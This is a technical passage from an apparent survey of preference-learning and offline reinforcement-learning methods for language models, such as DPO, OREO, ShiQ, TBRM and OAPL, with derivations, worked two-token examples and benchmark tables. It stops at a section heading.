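If DPO has to fit advantages, it has to learn more than what people want. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that Q-values mix the reward with the behaviour of the reference policy. In the two-token example, suppose the reference policy chooses a second A after a first A 90% of the time instead of half the time, and nothing else changes. The advantage of opening with A rises from 0.194 to 0.355, and that of B falls from −0.240 to −0.555. A reward model would not need to change, because the rewards are the same, but a DPO model would have to learn different advantages for the first token.

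The mixing can also make a simple objective complicated. Shi, Song and colleagues study a two-token task in which the first token's reward depends on only k of d features. A reward model fitted to take advantage of this has an error on the order of (k log d)/n after n comparisons. DPO also has to fit the value of what comes next, which may depend on all d features, so its error can't fall faster than d/n. With 10 relevant features out of 1,000, DPO's error would be roughly 14 times the reward model's, ignoring constants.

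That comparison somewhat overstates the reward model's advantage, because it assumes a fitting procedure that searches for the best set of k features, which is impractical when d is large. For a practical procedure, the guarantee is √((k log d)/n). This is no better than d/n once n reaches d², which is about where the lower bound for DPO begins to apply. The proof also covers only two tokens and a simple linear model. The broader point, that the policy must learn a harder function than the reward model, doesn't depend on those details.

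### When a tool or a user replies

An agent that runs commands or talks to people doesn't fully control its next state. Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, repeat the derivation for this case and find an extra term:

total reward = V(s₀) + Σ β log(π\*(aₜ|sₜ)/π_ref(aₜ|sₜ)) + Σ [ V(sₜ₊₁) − E V(sₜ₊₁) ].

Here an action is a whole message or tool call, and E averages over the possible replies. The last sum measures luck, meaning how much better the actual replies were than average. It is zero when replies are deterministic. Otherwise it differs between the two transcripts that a person compares, so it doesn't cancel, and DPO attributes the effect of luck to the model's actions.

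This matters for safety when, for example, an agent can finish a task with either a quick command or a careful one. The careful command always earns a reward of 0.5. The quick one earns 1 nine times out of ten, but one time in ten it deletes the user's files and earns −10. Its average reward is −0.1, so with β = 1 and a reference policy that uses both equally, the best policy runs the quick command 35% of the time. If people compare transcripts of the two commands, they prefer the quick one 62% of the time when it works and almost never when it deletes the files. Overall they prefer it in 56% of comparisons, so DPO learns to run it 56% of the time.

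DPO gives too little weight to the disaster because a comparison records only which transcript was better. Once people almost never prefer the bad transcript, making it ten times worse hardly changes the comparisons. A reward model also can't easily learn exactly how bad the disaster is. But it can at least give the two outcomes of the quick command different scores, and reinforcement learning then averages those scores correctly.

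The original formula also goes wrong here. If the whole transcript counts as one action, the formula for π\* makes good transcripts more likely and bad ones less likely. For this agent, it gives a 60% chance that the quick command runs and works, and almost no chance that it runs and fails. The agent can't achieve these probabilities because it chooses the command but not its result.

This error is easy to miss because the loss looks the same either way. The probability of a transcript includes the probability of each tool's reply, but that probability is the same whichever model is running, so it drops out of the ratio and leaves a sum over the agent's own tokens. Xiong and colleagues call this loss M-DPO and show that it is valid when the text so far fully determines the tool's output, as it usually does when a model runs code to solve a maths problem. Some earlier work had trained on the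 tool's output as if the model had written it.

Xiong and colleagues' multi-turn methods raised a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model from 46.1% to 51.2% on the MATH benchmark over several rounds of training with new answers. They say that M-DPO is biased for conversations with people or other models. They suggest training a value network to estimate the luck term and subtracting the estimate, but leave this for future work. They note that it would make direct methods less distinct from ordinary reinforcement learning.

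*Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) tries to avoid the problem by changing the penalty. Its method, DMPO, penalises the agent for visiting different states and actions from the reference policy, instead of penalising each choice separately. The normalising term is then the same for all states, and it cancels after DMPO adjusts for the length of each transcript. Later turns count for less in the resulting loss. With a discount factor of 0.9 and three turns, the weights are 1, 0.63 and 0.30.

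Shi, Yuan and colleagues motivate DMPO by arguing that DPO's normalising term depends on the state and so can't cancel over several turns. The token-level derivation shows that it does cancel when transitions are deterministic. When transitions are stochastic, DMPO has the same problem as DPO, because its formula for the best policy assumes that the agent can visit states in any proportion. They concede that in general no loss can rigorously optimise the objective in such environments, and call theirs a good approximation. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) nevertheless uses DMPO to train agents that type commands into a terminal, because it says DPO ignores the changing state of the environment.

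Other recent work varies in how well it meets the condition that transitions are deterministic. *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (2025) states the condition explicitly and derives its loss for software tasks that meet it. In *DiaTool-DPO* (2025), the next state can be a user's reply to a question about missing details, which is much harder to predict. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) describes an agent that can't see the user's goal or the full state of a database. Two users may send identical messages but want different things, so the same reply from the agent can lead to different next states.

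A more promising approach is to compare single decisions, as *Davinci-Tool* (2026) does in environments that it can restore to an earlier point. Each of its 1,150 comparisons contains two decisions made in the same context, and the label depends on how the task turned out after each one. The two decisions' advantages differ by the same amount as their Q-values, even when replies are uncertain, so the log-ratios are right as long as the labels reflect Q-values.

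Labels based on a single continuation don't quite do that. In the example with the two commands, the agent would still learn to run the quick command 56% of the time. If the developers instead ran many continuations of each decision and averaged the results, they would compare −0.1 with 0.5, and DPO would learn the correct 35%.

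## Training on scored reasoning with a separate value network

Training data for mathematics rarely contain comparisons between answers. Instead, a model attempts each problem several times, and a program marks an attempt right if its final answer matches the known one. To use DPO on such data, developers have to pair right attempts with wrong ones, which leaves out every problem where all the attempts received the same mark.

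Several methods train directly on rewards from a checking program, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong, so they don't need a Bradley-Terry model or have to infer human preferences. Like DPO, they use the soft Bellman equation, in their case to fit a policy together with a separate network for V. For alignment, using a checker removes one source of doubt, because anyone can read and test it. But most checkers score only the final answer, so a right answer gets the full reward even if the reasoning is wrong.

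### Path consistency learning

These methods build on soft Bellman consistency, the condition that DPO uses only in summed form:

V(s) − V(s') = r(s,a) − β log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)).

Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues turned this condition into a training method called path consistency learning in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning* (2017). They used an entropy bonus in place of the reference policy. According to the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a follow-up called Trust-PCL added a penalty on relative entropy (KL divergence).

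Nachum and colleagues proved that only the optimal policy and its value satisfy the condition for every state and every action. For text, the reason is short. Solving the condition for the policy gives

π(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp( (r(s,a) + V(s') − V(s)) / β ).

These probabilities must add up to 1, so the values of the next states determine V(s). A finished answer has a value of 0, so the condition fixes the value of every text one token from the end, then two tokens from the end, and so on back to the prompt. These values determine the policy.

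The condition holds along bad paths as well as good ones. In the two-token example, subtracting an answer's advantages from its reward gives 1.240, the value of the prompt, for both AA and the worst answer, AB. Because the log-ratios correct for poor actions, a learner can use attempts from any policy, including an old or incompetent one. Ordinary Q-learning lacks this correction and can't safely use rewards from several steps ahead, because the rewards that follow a poor action provide little information about the value of acting optimally.

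The algorithm sums the condition over several consecutive steps and trains both the policy and the value network to reduce the squared difference between its two sides. On small tasks such as reversing a string or adding numbers in base 3, it matched or beat a standard actor-critic method, with the clearest advantage on the hardest tasks. The researchers also merged the two networks into one, an idea that later work applied to a language model's logits.

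Squaring the error causes a problem when transitions are random. A lucky or unlucky next state produces an error even if the policy and values are perfect, and these errors no longer average out to zero once squared. This problem doesn't arise with plain text because its transitions are deterministic.

### What the recorded attempts leave open

Enforcing the condition at every token gives 300 conditions for a 300-token answer, instead of the one given by DPO's single sum. But the theorem covers every possible action in every state, and a dataset contains very few of them.

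When the two-token data contain only AA and BA, DPO can't distinguish the best policy from one that gives all the credit to the first token. A separate value function doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because it can be fitted to either policy. With values of 2 after A, 1 after B and 1.620 at the start, the policy that credits only the first token also satisfies the condition at every recorded token.

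A value network trained on real answers could memorise whether each unfinished solution ended well. It would then assign all the credit to the token where two attempts first diverge. Like DPO, the network has to generalise to locate a mistake, for example by learning from many other problems that a solution with an arithmetic error usually fails.

### How OREO trains the two networks

Wang and colleagues presented Offline Reasoning Optimization (OREO) in December 2024, in the same paper as their objection that DPO does no credit assignment. OREO learns from a fixed set of attempts, each with a final reward R. At each token t, it computes the error

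eₜ = V(sₜ) − R + Σ β log(π(aᵢ|sᵢ)/π_ref(aᵢ|sᵢ)),

where the sum runs from token t to the end of the answer. If the condition holds everywhere, every error is zero.

Both losses average the squared errors over the answer. The value loss updates only the value network, and the policy loss updates only the policy. In the error at token t, the policy loss treats the log-ratios of all later tokens as fixed, which is called stopping the gradient. Otherwise, the 300th token of an answer would affect 300 errors and the first token only one, so training would concentrate on the end. The policy loss also includes a small penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

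Suppose the value network scores an unfinished solution 0.8 before a mistake and 0.1 after it, and the attempt fails. At the start of training the log-ratios are zero, so the error is 0.8 for every token up to and including the mistake, and 0.1 for the tokens after it. The update lowers each token's probability in proportion to its error, so it penalises the correct early steps as much as the mistake, and the later tokens much less.

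Other attempts offset this. If the values are accurate, 80% of attempts with the same early steps succeed. Each success has an error of −0.2, which raises the probability of those steps, and each failure has an error of 0.8, which lowers it. These effects cancel on average, because 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.2 × 0.8. Only 10% of attempts succeed after the mistake, so the average error for the mistaken step is 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.7, which equals the drop in value. OREO can thus find the mistake on average, given enough attempts and an accurate value network.

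Wang and colleagues also tested two variants. The step-level variant treats a whole reasoning step as one action. It performed about as well as the token-level version, and slightly better on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The researchers suggest that the values of individual tokens are noisy. The answer-level variant trains the policy only on the error at the prompt, so it weights every token equally, as DPO does. It did worse than the token-level version. This result is better evidence for token-level values than the comparison with DPO, because the answer-level variant uses the same attempts and the same kind of loss as the token-level version.

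### Results from 2024

The table gives the percentage of problems solved. MATH contains competition problems, and in ALFWorld a 2-billion-parameter model carries out household tasks in a text simulator. Rejection sampling means imitating only the successful attempts.

| Method | MATH, 1.5B model | MATH, 7B model | ALFWorld, familiar settings | ALFWorld, new settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 47.5 | 46.8 | 62.9 | 67.2 |
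| Rejection sampling | 50.3 | 47.2 | 79.3 | 68.7 |
| DPO | 49.2 | 47.2 | 64.3 | 69.4 |
| OREO | 52.5 | 49.2 | 80.7 | 79.1 |

These were small models even in 2024, so the gaps between methods matter more than the scores. OREO beats rejection sampling by about 2 points on MATH. Its lead on new ALFWorld settings is much larger, but that test has only 134 tasks, so 10 points is about 13 tasks. Over three rounds of training on new attempts, OREO kept improving, while rejection sampling began to level off. Wang and colleagues attribute this difference to OREO's use of failed attempts, which rejection sampling discards.

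The value network can also guide a beam search after training. The model keeps several partial solutions, writes several possible next steps for each, and keeps those with the highest values. Keeping seven partial solutions raised accuracy on 500 MATH problems by 17.9% in relative terms, compared with writing a single solution, although each round of the search generates 49 candidate steps.

### Whether the value network can find a mistake

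If soft Bellman consistency held exactly, the advantage implied by the policy's log-ratios at each step would equal the change in the value network's output. Wang and colleagues compare the two on a word problem in which the model wrongly concludes that Betty now has $80. At that step the value network's output drops from 0.816 to 0.385, while the implicit advantage barely moves. Both measures rank the correct step above the wrong one, but on a harder problem from the MATH dataset, only the value network does.

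They attribute this to the softmax bottleneck. A language model uses a single linear layer to compute the probabilities of all possible next tokens from one internal state, so it has to score each token before processing it. The value network, by contrast, receives the text with the new step included.

The small implicit advantage may reflect unfinished training as well as a limit of the architecture. OREO used β = 0.03, so an implicit advantage of −0.431 would require the policy to make the wrong step about 1.7 million times less likely than the reference policy does. One pass through the training data is unlikely to change a probability that much.

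Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, systematically tested how often PPO's value networks are right. They stopped solutions at several points, generated many continuations from each point, and measured how often the continuations succeeded. They then checked whether the network correctly predicted if the success rate would rise or fall between neighbouring points. The network did no better than chance, predicting correctly 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% at the end.

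The changing policy wasn't the cause, since a network trained on a fixed policy scored 50.5%, and only 51.2% when changes too small to measure reliably were ignored. The paper proposes a network that adds up a contribution from every token, which scored 52.7% on all changes and 53.9% on the clearer ones. These scores are still poor, yet training with this network raised average mathematics scores by 7.0 and 8.4 points on two models.

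PPO's value networks differ from OREO's, whose values include the penalty for leaving the reference policy. But both learn mostly from final results, and every token in an attempt shares the same result. OREO's search results suggest that its values help in choosing between steps, but they don't show that a drop in value reliably marks an error. Anyone who wants to use such a network to monitor reasoning should first test whether it does. Even a perfect network would predict only what the checker will accept.

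### Direct Q-function optimization

Two months before OREO, *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced nearly the same method from a different starting point, soft actor-critic, which trains separate networks for Q, V and the policy. The paper uses the version of Q that includes the reference policy and replaces it with V(s) + β log π(a|s), leaving only the policy and value networks. Wang and colleagues note that the two methods are the same without their respective additions.

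Direct Q-function optimization also gives more weight, up to a factor of about 2.7, to attempts that the current policy is more likely to produce than the reference policy was. It does this because the attempts came from the reference policy, but the value network should learn an average over what the current policy would do. Removing these weights from the policy loss lowered accuracy on GSM8K by at least 3.8 points. The weights matter because training never reaches the exact solution, where every attempt would imply the same value for the prompt and the weights would make no difference.

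The other addition is a setting, λ, that controls how much training relies on the value network. At λ = 1, training uses the final reward at every token, as OREO does. At λ = 0.95, the final reward counts for less than 1% a hundred tokens before the end, and the network's estimates make up the rest. Lowering λ from 1 to 0.95 reduced accuracy on GSM8K from 64.5% to 60.2%. The network's estimates were apparently a worse guide than the final reward, which fits the coin-toss findings for PPO.

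Ji and colleagues also compared their token-level method with direct reward optimization, which uses the same losses but treats the whole answer as one action. On MATH with a Qwen model, the token-level method scored 74.2% and direct reward optimization scored 66.9%. With a Gemma model, the gap was only 24.9% to 24.6%. Scores for partly finished solutions should help a token-level method most. The researchers added some of these scores by checking whether any of 20 continuations from each point succeeded, and gained about half a point on GSM8K and 0.3 points on MATH.

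In the paper's example, a problem about baseball cards, the value falls from 0.67 to 0.10 at a wrong equation. It climbs back to 0.47 when the model identifies a contradiction, although the solution stays wrong.

When Wang and colleagues trained a model on their own data with direct Q-function optimization, it solved 49.4% of MATH problems, compared with 52.5% for OREO. The original code wasn't public, so they wrote their own version, and the gap may partly reflect the implementation.

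### Later offline training without a value network

A value network needs memory and tuning, and Zhang points out that it is a second model that must be updated as the policy changes. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (Oh, Choi and colleagues, 2025) trains on the same kind of fixed, scored attempts without a value network or the soft Bellman equation.

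The paper focuses on gradient entanglement. Right and wrong solutions to a problem share many tokens, so an update that makes the wrong solution less likely also makes necessary steps in the right one less likely. A value network could in principle protect those steps. The paper's method instead reduces the weight of a wrong attempt before training has lowered its probability too far.

The baseline rewards right attempts with +1 and wrong ones with −1, and weights each update by the attempt's average probability per token. A wrong attempt therefore loses influence as it becomes unlikely, but by then it may already have harmed the steps it shares with right attempts. Future Policy Approximation instead computes the weight from a prediction of the later model. It makes this prediction by extending each logit's movement away from the reference model, by a factor of two for one of the models.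 The prediction was fairly accurate. Extending the model at step 5,000 cut the KL divergence between it and the actual model at step 20,000 from 12.69 to 0.67.

| Average over seven mathematics benchmarks | DPO | Baseline | Future Policy Approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4B | 47.9 | 46.3 | 51.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | 45.6 | 47.4 | 49.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 29.7 | 29.7 | 30.9 |

Reweighting only the wrong attempts gave 47.9 on the first model, and reweighting only the right attempts made training collapse. The method reached 73% on a set of MATH problems in about 3 hours, including data generation. DAPO, which keeps generating new attempts during training, took about 17 hours. *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5* (2026) likewise argues that offline training can compete on reasoning, partly because developers can generate the attempts once and reuse them in many training runs.

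Oh and colleagues show that a method can beat DPO on scored attempts without assigning credit to individual steps. They didn't test OREO or direct Q-function optimization, so their results don't settle whether a value network is worth adding.

### Consistency for diffusion language models

The one-step condition has recently proved useful for models that don't generate text from left to right, such as diffusion language models. These start with a fully masked answer and reveal a few tokens at a time, in varying order. Many orders lead to the same answer, so computing its total probability is impractical, and methods that need it, like DPO, have to approximate it. The one-step condition helps because the probability of the tokens revealed in a single step is easy to compute.

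Singh and Belilovsky (2026), in *RL Post-Training Diffusion Language Models Along Their Own Generation Paths*, use this in Potential-Anchored Consistency of Transitions (PACT). A small network reads the model's internal state and outputs a potential f, which corresponds to V/β. For a sample of steps in each answer, training minimises

( log-ratio of the revealed tokens − [ f(next state) − f(current state) ] )²,

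plus a term that pulls f towards the final reward divided by β. A step that raises the potential becomes more likely, and a step that leaves it unchanged stays close to the reference policy, even in a correct answer.

PACT raised the accuracy of LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model, from 79.2% to 89.1% on GSM8K, from 32.4% to 44.4% on 500 MATH problems, and from 26.9% to 99.5% on small Sudoku puzzles. Its average over four tasks was 78.2%, compared with 74.5% for the next best method. These figures use the checkpoint with the best test score, which inflates them somewhat, although the researchers chose checkpoints the same way for the three baselines they retrained.

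Singh and Belilovsky argue that a condition on the whole path lets errors at different steps cancel, as they can in DPO. TraFL, a method with one condition per answer, peaked at 83.4% on GSM8K in their tests and then declined. But TraFL also must approximate the probability of the whole answer, so cancelling errors may explain only part of the gap.

The potential f isn't exactly the soft value. For example, if β = 0.1 and half of all attempts from a state succeed, the final-reward term pulls f towards 5, the average of 0 and 10, while the soft value is log(½e¹⁰ + ½) ≈ 9.3. Singh and Belilovsky accept this difference because estimating the exact potential would require many extra continuations or produce very noisy targets.

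PACT also relies on one-step changes in value, whereas direct Q-function optimization worked best when it used the final reward instead. One-step changes probably work for PACT because it generates new attempts from the current policy throughout training, so its potential network keeps learning from the states that the policy reaches. Because PACT is an online method, its results don't show that one-step consistency would work as well on a fixed set of attempts.

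## Training on scored reasoning with the model's own logits as Q-values

A language model can do without a separate value network, because its logits can store the values as well as the policy.

Suppose that each logit, ℓ(s,a), is a soft Q-value with the reference policy folded in, divided by β. Then the same list of numbers also gives the soft value and the policy:

v(s) = log Σₐ exp(ℓ(s,a)) = V(s)/β,

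log π(a|s) = ℓ(s,a) − v(s).

The second formula is the softmax that language models already use to turn logits into probabilities. In the two-token example, the folded Q-values after a first A are 1.307 and −0.693, and β is 1, so these are also the logits. The first formula gives log(3.695 + 0.500) = 1.434, the same soft value as before, and the second gives a probability of 0.881 for another A.

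This works because adding the same constant to every logit in a state doesn't change the policy. DPO leaves that constant undetermined, but Q-learning can use it to represent the state's value.

The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) says that applying value-based methods to language models is not straightforward because these models are set up as policies. It describes two solutions: train the model itself with a value-learning loss, or freeze it and train a separate value network. The methods below use the first solution. Clavier and colleagues note that Han Guo and colleagues had already applied path consistency learning to logits in 2022, but kept a second copy of the network in memory to supply the values.

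### ShiQ: three repairs to Q-learning

Clavier and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Cohere, call their method ShiQ, short for "Shifted-Q". They begin with the obvious approach, which treats the logits as unfolded Q-values and minimises the squared error in the soft Bellman equation at every token:

( r(s,a) + V(s') − Q(s,a) )².

With enough data, this loss has the right solution, but it suits language models badly in three ways.

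The first problem is that generating text from unfolded Q-values requires the reference model as well as the trained one. Standard sampling settings, such as temperature, would also need adjusting. ShiQ avoids both by using folded Q-values divided by β.

The second problem appears at the start of training. If every reward is zero, the reference policy is already optimal and training should not change it. But the level of the reference model's logits is arbitrary, so they usually violate the Bellman equation. Suppose both reference logits in the two-token example are 3 before the first token and 1 after a first A. Then v is 3.693 before the first token and 1.693 after A, and the error for a first A is log ½ + 1.693 − 3 = −2. Training would try to correct this error even though the policy is optimal, and in a neural network the correction can also change the probabilities.

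ShiQ therefore measures logits and values as differences from the reference model's:

β( ℓ(s,a) − ℓ_ref(s,a) ) = r(s,a) + β( v(s') − v_ref(s') ).

When the reward is zero and the logits equal the reference logits, both sides are zero and nothing changes. This is potential-based shaping, so the best policy stays the same. The soft value V(s) is now β(v(s) − v_ref(s)), which measures how far training has raised the level of the logits in that state.

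The third problem is that a reward at the end of an answer spreads backwards slowly. If each state had its own separate logits, the first update would affect only the last token, the second update the last two, and so on. A 300-token answer would need 300 updates before the first token learned anything. ShiQ instead adds up the consistency condition from each token to the end, so the final reward R reaches every token at once:

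( R − β Σ log(π/π_ref) − β( v(s) − v_ref(s) ) )².

The sum covers the current token and all later ones. This is the squared error that OREO uses, except that the level of the logits replaces the value network's output.

Clavier and colleagues prove that minimising the loss gives the optimal policy if the data contain every answer the reference model could produce, which no real dataset does. They prove the same result for a simpler version with one squared error per answer, measured at the prompt.

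### What ShiQ achieved

The single-turn tests used Cohere's 7-billion-parameter Command R7B and fixed sets of answers about helpfulness, harmlessness and general instructions. A reward model scored the answers, so ShiQ still needed a reward model here, though it didn't need a value network. Clavier and colleagues acknowledge that ShiQ's only safeguard against exploiting flaws in the learned reward is the penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

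ShiQ reached about the same reward as contrastive policy gradient (CoPG) but needs only one scored answer per prompt, while CoPG needs two. DPO reached lower rewards than both methods on the helpfulness and harmlessness data. On the general instructions, DPO reached similar rewards but moved much further from the reference model.

Removing the second repair made results worse, and without the third, the model learned little from the final reward. The version with one squared error per answer did as well as full ShiQ, so enforcing consistency at every token had no visible benefit.

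An experiment in a small grid world shows when finer detail in the rewards might help. With a single reward of 7 points at the goal, ShiQ, DPO and CoPG all reached it. When the researchers moved 4 of those points to a square along the way, only ShiQ consistently collected both rewards. DPO and CoPG learned from the total for each path, which doesn't show where the points came from.

Clavier and colleagues ran the multi-turn test on BFCL-V3, a benchmark in which a model calls software functions over several turns and a program checks the outcome. ShiQ earned more reward than multi-turn versions of DPO and CoPG, but it received the reward for each turn, while they received only the sum. A version of ShiQ with one squared error per turn did equally well, which suggests that the extra reward information caused the improvement. The test set had only 40 examples, so each one counts for 2.5 percentage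 points.

### One squared error per answer

Yuan and colleagues build their whole method, Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization (TBRM), on a single error per answer. A Bellman residual is the amount by which the two sides of the Bellman equation differ. Adding up the residuals over an answer cancels the values in the middle and leaves

v(prompt) + Σ log(π/π_ref) − r/β,

where r is the reward for the whole answer. Training minimises the square of this sum. Apart from ShiQ's shift, it is the simpler version of ShiQ.

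The two-token example shows what training has to achieve. The table starts from a reference model whose logits are all 0, so v(prompt) is log 2 ≈ 0.693.

| Answer | Reward | Residual at the start | Residual for the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 2 | 0.693 + 0 − 2 = −1.307 | 1.240 + 0.760 − 2 = 0 |
| AB | 0 | 0.693 + 0 − 0 = 0.693 | 1.240 − 1.240 − 0 = 0 |
| BA | 1 | 0.693 + 0 − 1 = −0.307 | 1.240 − 0.240 − 1 = 0 |
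| BB | 1 | 0.693 + 0 − 1 = −0.307 | 1.240 − 0.240 − 1 = 0 |

A negative residual means the answer was better than v(prompt) predicted, and training makes it more likely. A positive residual has the opposite effect.

Subtracting one answer's residual from another's removes v(prompt). For AA and AB, this leaves (0.760 + 1.240) − (2 − 0) = 0. The first term is the difference in implicit reward, which DPO puts into its logistic function, and the second term is the difference in true reward. DPO has to use a logistic function because a comparison records only which answer won. When the rewards are known, a method can fit the difference directly, as CoPG does. TBRM keeps v(prompt), so it can learn from a single answer to each problem.

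The value v has to change along with the policy. Yuan and colleagues give an example with two answers, worth 1 and 0, where β is 0.1 and the only available policies are the uniform one and the optimal one. If v stays at its initial value of 0, the squared residuals sum to 100 for the uniform policy and 173 for the optimal one, so training stays at the uniform policy. If v changes too, the sum for the optimal policy can fall to 0.

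TBRM trains the level of the logits only at the prompt. After that, its loss contains only probabilities, which don't depend on the level. The later logits therefore give advantages but not values, even though the method treats them as Q-values. In ShiQ, by contrast, the level is meaningful at every token.

### The guarantee and its dependence on length

Yuan and colleagues prove that TBRM can find a near-optimal policy from data that any other policy produced. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the trained policy falls short of the best penalised policy by at most

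√( H C ( β²ε + H²d/n ) ).

H is the length of an answer, n is the number of answers, d is the number of parameters in the network, ε is the gap between the final training loss and the lowest possible loss, and C measures coverage. The proof assumes deterministic transitions and a network that can represent the optimal Q-function.

The hard part of the proof is showing that small residuals on the training data imply small residuals on the answers the new policy will write. The usual approach compares the probabilities of whole answers, but small differences per token compound over a long answer. If the new policy makes each of 1,000 tokens 1.1 times as likely, it makes the whole answer about 10⁴¹ times as likely.

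TBRM's proof avoids this by splitting each answer's residual into an average for the prompt and a change at each token. Given the text so far, each change averages zero under the policy that produced the data. Products of different parts therefore also average zero, so the average squared residual equals the sum of the parts' average squares, and every part must be small if the total is small. Each part then needs good coverage only at its own step, so the formula contains H but no term exponential in H.

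This partly answers the objection that errors at different tokens can cancel when summed over a whole answer. They can cancel in one answer, but not across all the answers a policy might produce.

For text, however, C can itself grow exponentially with answer length, because covering states means covering whole answers, as in the similar bound for DPO. If the data come from a policy that picks each token at random from two options, and the new policy always writes the same 20 tokens, C is about a million. C also has to allow for every policy the network can represent, including ones training would never reach.

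The other term is also far too large for real models. In the experiments, d was up to 7 billion and n was about 97,000, so the bound is much larger than any possible difference in reward. The theorem explains why one error per answer can be enough, but it can't predict how well a language model will do.

### Results against PPO and GRPO

Yuan and colleagues compared TBRM with two standard algorithms. One of them, PPO, makes tokens more likely when they lead to better results than its value network predicted. It also limits, or clips, the benefit of changing a token's probability too far in one update.

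Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) replaces the value network with a group of answers to the same problem. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If one answer in four is right, the right one gets a score of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. GRPO then uses these scores in PPO's clipped objective.

The researchers trained two Qwen2.5-Math models on about 17,400 competition problems. Each of the 760 updates used 128 problems, and answers were limited to 2,048 tokens. The table below shows the percentage of problems that the 7-billion-parameter model solved. AIME is a contest for strong high-school students, and the last column averages all six benchmarks in the study.

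| Method | Answers per problem in training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 10.6 | 2.8 | 67.4 | 25.8 |
| PPO | 1 | 25.4 | 13.2 | 76.4 | 41.9 |
| TBRM | 1 | 24.1 | 13.2 | 78.6 | 42.9 |
| GRPO | 4 | 28.9 | 10.7 | 79.8 | 44.1 |
| TBRM | 4 | 30.5 | 13.1 | 79.8 | 45.4 |

TBRM averages about a point higher than PPO or GRPO with the same number of answers, and about 0.8 points higher for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. These differences are small. On AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, TBRM leads GRPO by about half a problem. Yuan and colleagues don't report how much scores vary between training runs. They also used the recommended learning rate for PPO and GRPO but a rate at least twice as high for TBRM, which may account for some of the gap.

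The savings in memory and time are clearer. With one answer per problem, TBRM used a third less GPU memory than PPO and took 22.5% less time. It was also 3.1 times as fast as GRPO with four answers per problem, but scored 1.3 points lower on average. All of these comparisons used small models that are far less capable than current systems.

The choice of β shows how far such training stays from its theoretical solution. Yuan and colleagues set β to 0.002, so if a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, r/β is 500 for a right answer. At the optimum, the probability of a right answer relative to a wrong one would be multiplied by e⁵⁰⁰, and the model would almost never fail a problem that it had any real chance of solving. In practice, v(prompt) probably works more like a moving baseline. If it has reached 300, a right answer has a residual of −200 and becomes more likely, while a wrong one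 has a residual of 300 and becomes less likely. The large scaled rewards may also explain why TBRM works without ShiQ's shift, since the initial level of the logits is probably small next to 500.

### Comparing answers within a group

An error in v(prompt) shifts the residuals of all answers to that problem by the same amount. With several answers per problem, subtracting the average of the other answers' residuals from each answer's residual removes the shift and makes updates less noisy.

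An October 2026 experiment tried this with a small Qwen model on Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The best accuracy during training was 73%, compared with 61% for plain TBRM. The model solved 84% of test puzzles within 16 attempts, up from 74%, but its success rate on a single attempt fell from 55% to 46%. Stopping after 100 updates instead of 150 gave 78% within 16 attempts and 56% on a single attempt. The subtraction made training steadier, but results on one type of puzzle are weak evidence that it makes a better model.

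Larger projects use a close relative of TBRM that calculates the value from a group of answers instead of reading it from the logits. Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, call their version OAPL. It estimates

V(prompt) = β log( average of exp(r/β) over the group )

and then minimises the square of β log(π/π_ref) − (r − V). If two answers out of eight are right and β is 0.1, the estimate is 0.861. Right answers then have an advantage of 0.139 and wrong ones −0.861.

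In OAPL, π_ref is the copy of the model that generated the answers. In large training systems, this copy is often out of date. Even with the same weights, it can give slightly different probabilities from the model being trained, because it runs on separate software. PPO and GRPO assume that answers come from the current model, so developers usually reweight old answers to correct for the difference, but OAPL doesn't need this correction.

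Ritter and colleagues found that OAPL beat GRPO with reweighting on three sets of competition problems. OAPL also needed about a third as many generated answers to match DeepCoder, a coding model trained with a modified GRPO. Training remained stable even when the copy of the model generating the answers was 400 updates behind. This stability is better evidence for learning from old answers than the TBRM experiments, where the current model generated the answers for each update.

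OAPL has a drawback for safety because it regularly replaces π_ref with a newer copy of the model and doesn't penalise drift from the original model. The model stays close to the previous copy in each round, but over many rounds it can move a long way towards whatever the reward favours, including behaviour that is rewarded only because the reward is flawed.

*KARL* (2026) uses OAPL to train an agent that answers questions by searching for information, and reports that OAPL avoids many of the workarounds usually needed to keep large-scale training stable.

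Other methods replace V with the group's average reward. Ritter and colleagues cite the training of Moonshot's Kimi K2 model as an example. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) shows that such losses are generally biased, meaning their solution isn't the best penalised policy.

Suppose, for example, that two answers have rewards of 1 and 0, the reference policy gives each a probability of one half, and β is 0.1. The average reward is 0.5, so a residual of zero for the right answer would require a probability of ½e⁵, or about 74. Because a probability can't exceed 1, training settles on a compromise that gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.33%, compared with 0.005% under the correct soft value.

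This bias may be useful. *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic* (2026) argues that it stops the policy from committing too strongly to the highest rewards in a limited sample. How cautious the policy becomes depends on how the method calculates advantages. The paper recommends subtracting the group's average reward and then adding β, which made training on old answers more robust in its experiments.

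## Choosing the data, and when to train a reward model first

A program that checks answers can score every answer a model writes, but people can compare only a small share of them. Developers who rely on people have to choose which answers to show them, and whether to fit a reward model to their preferences or train the policy on those preferences directly. Skipping the reward model usually changes the results in experiments, although in theory it makes no difference, and the reasons also affect which answers people should compare.

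### When both routes lead to the same policy

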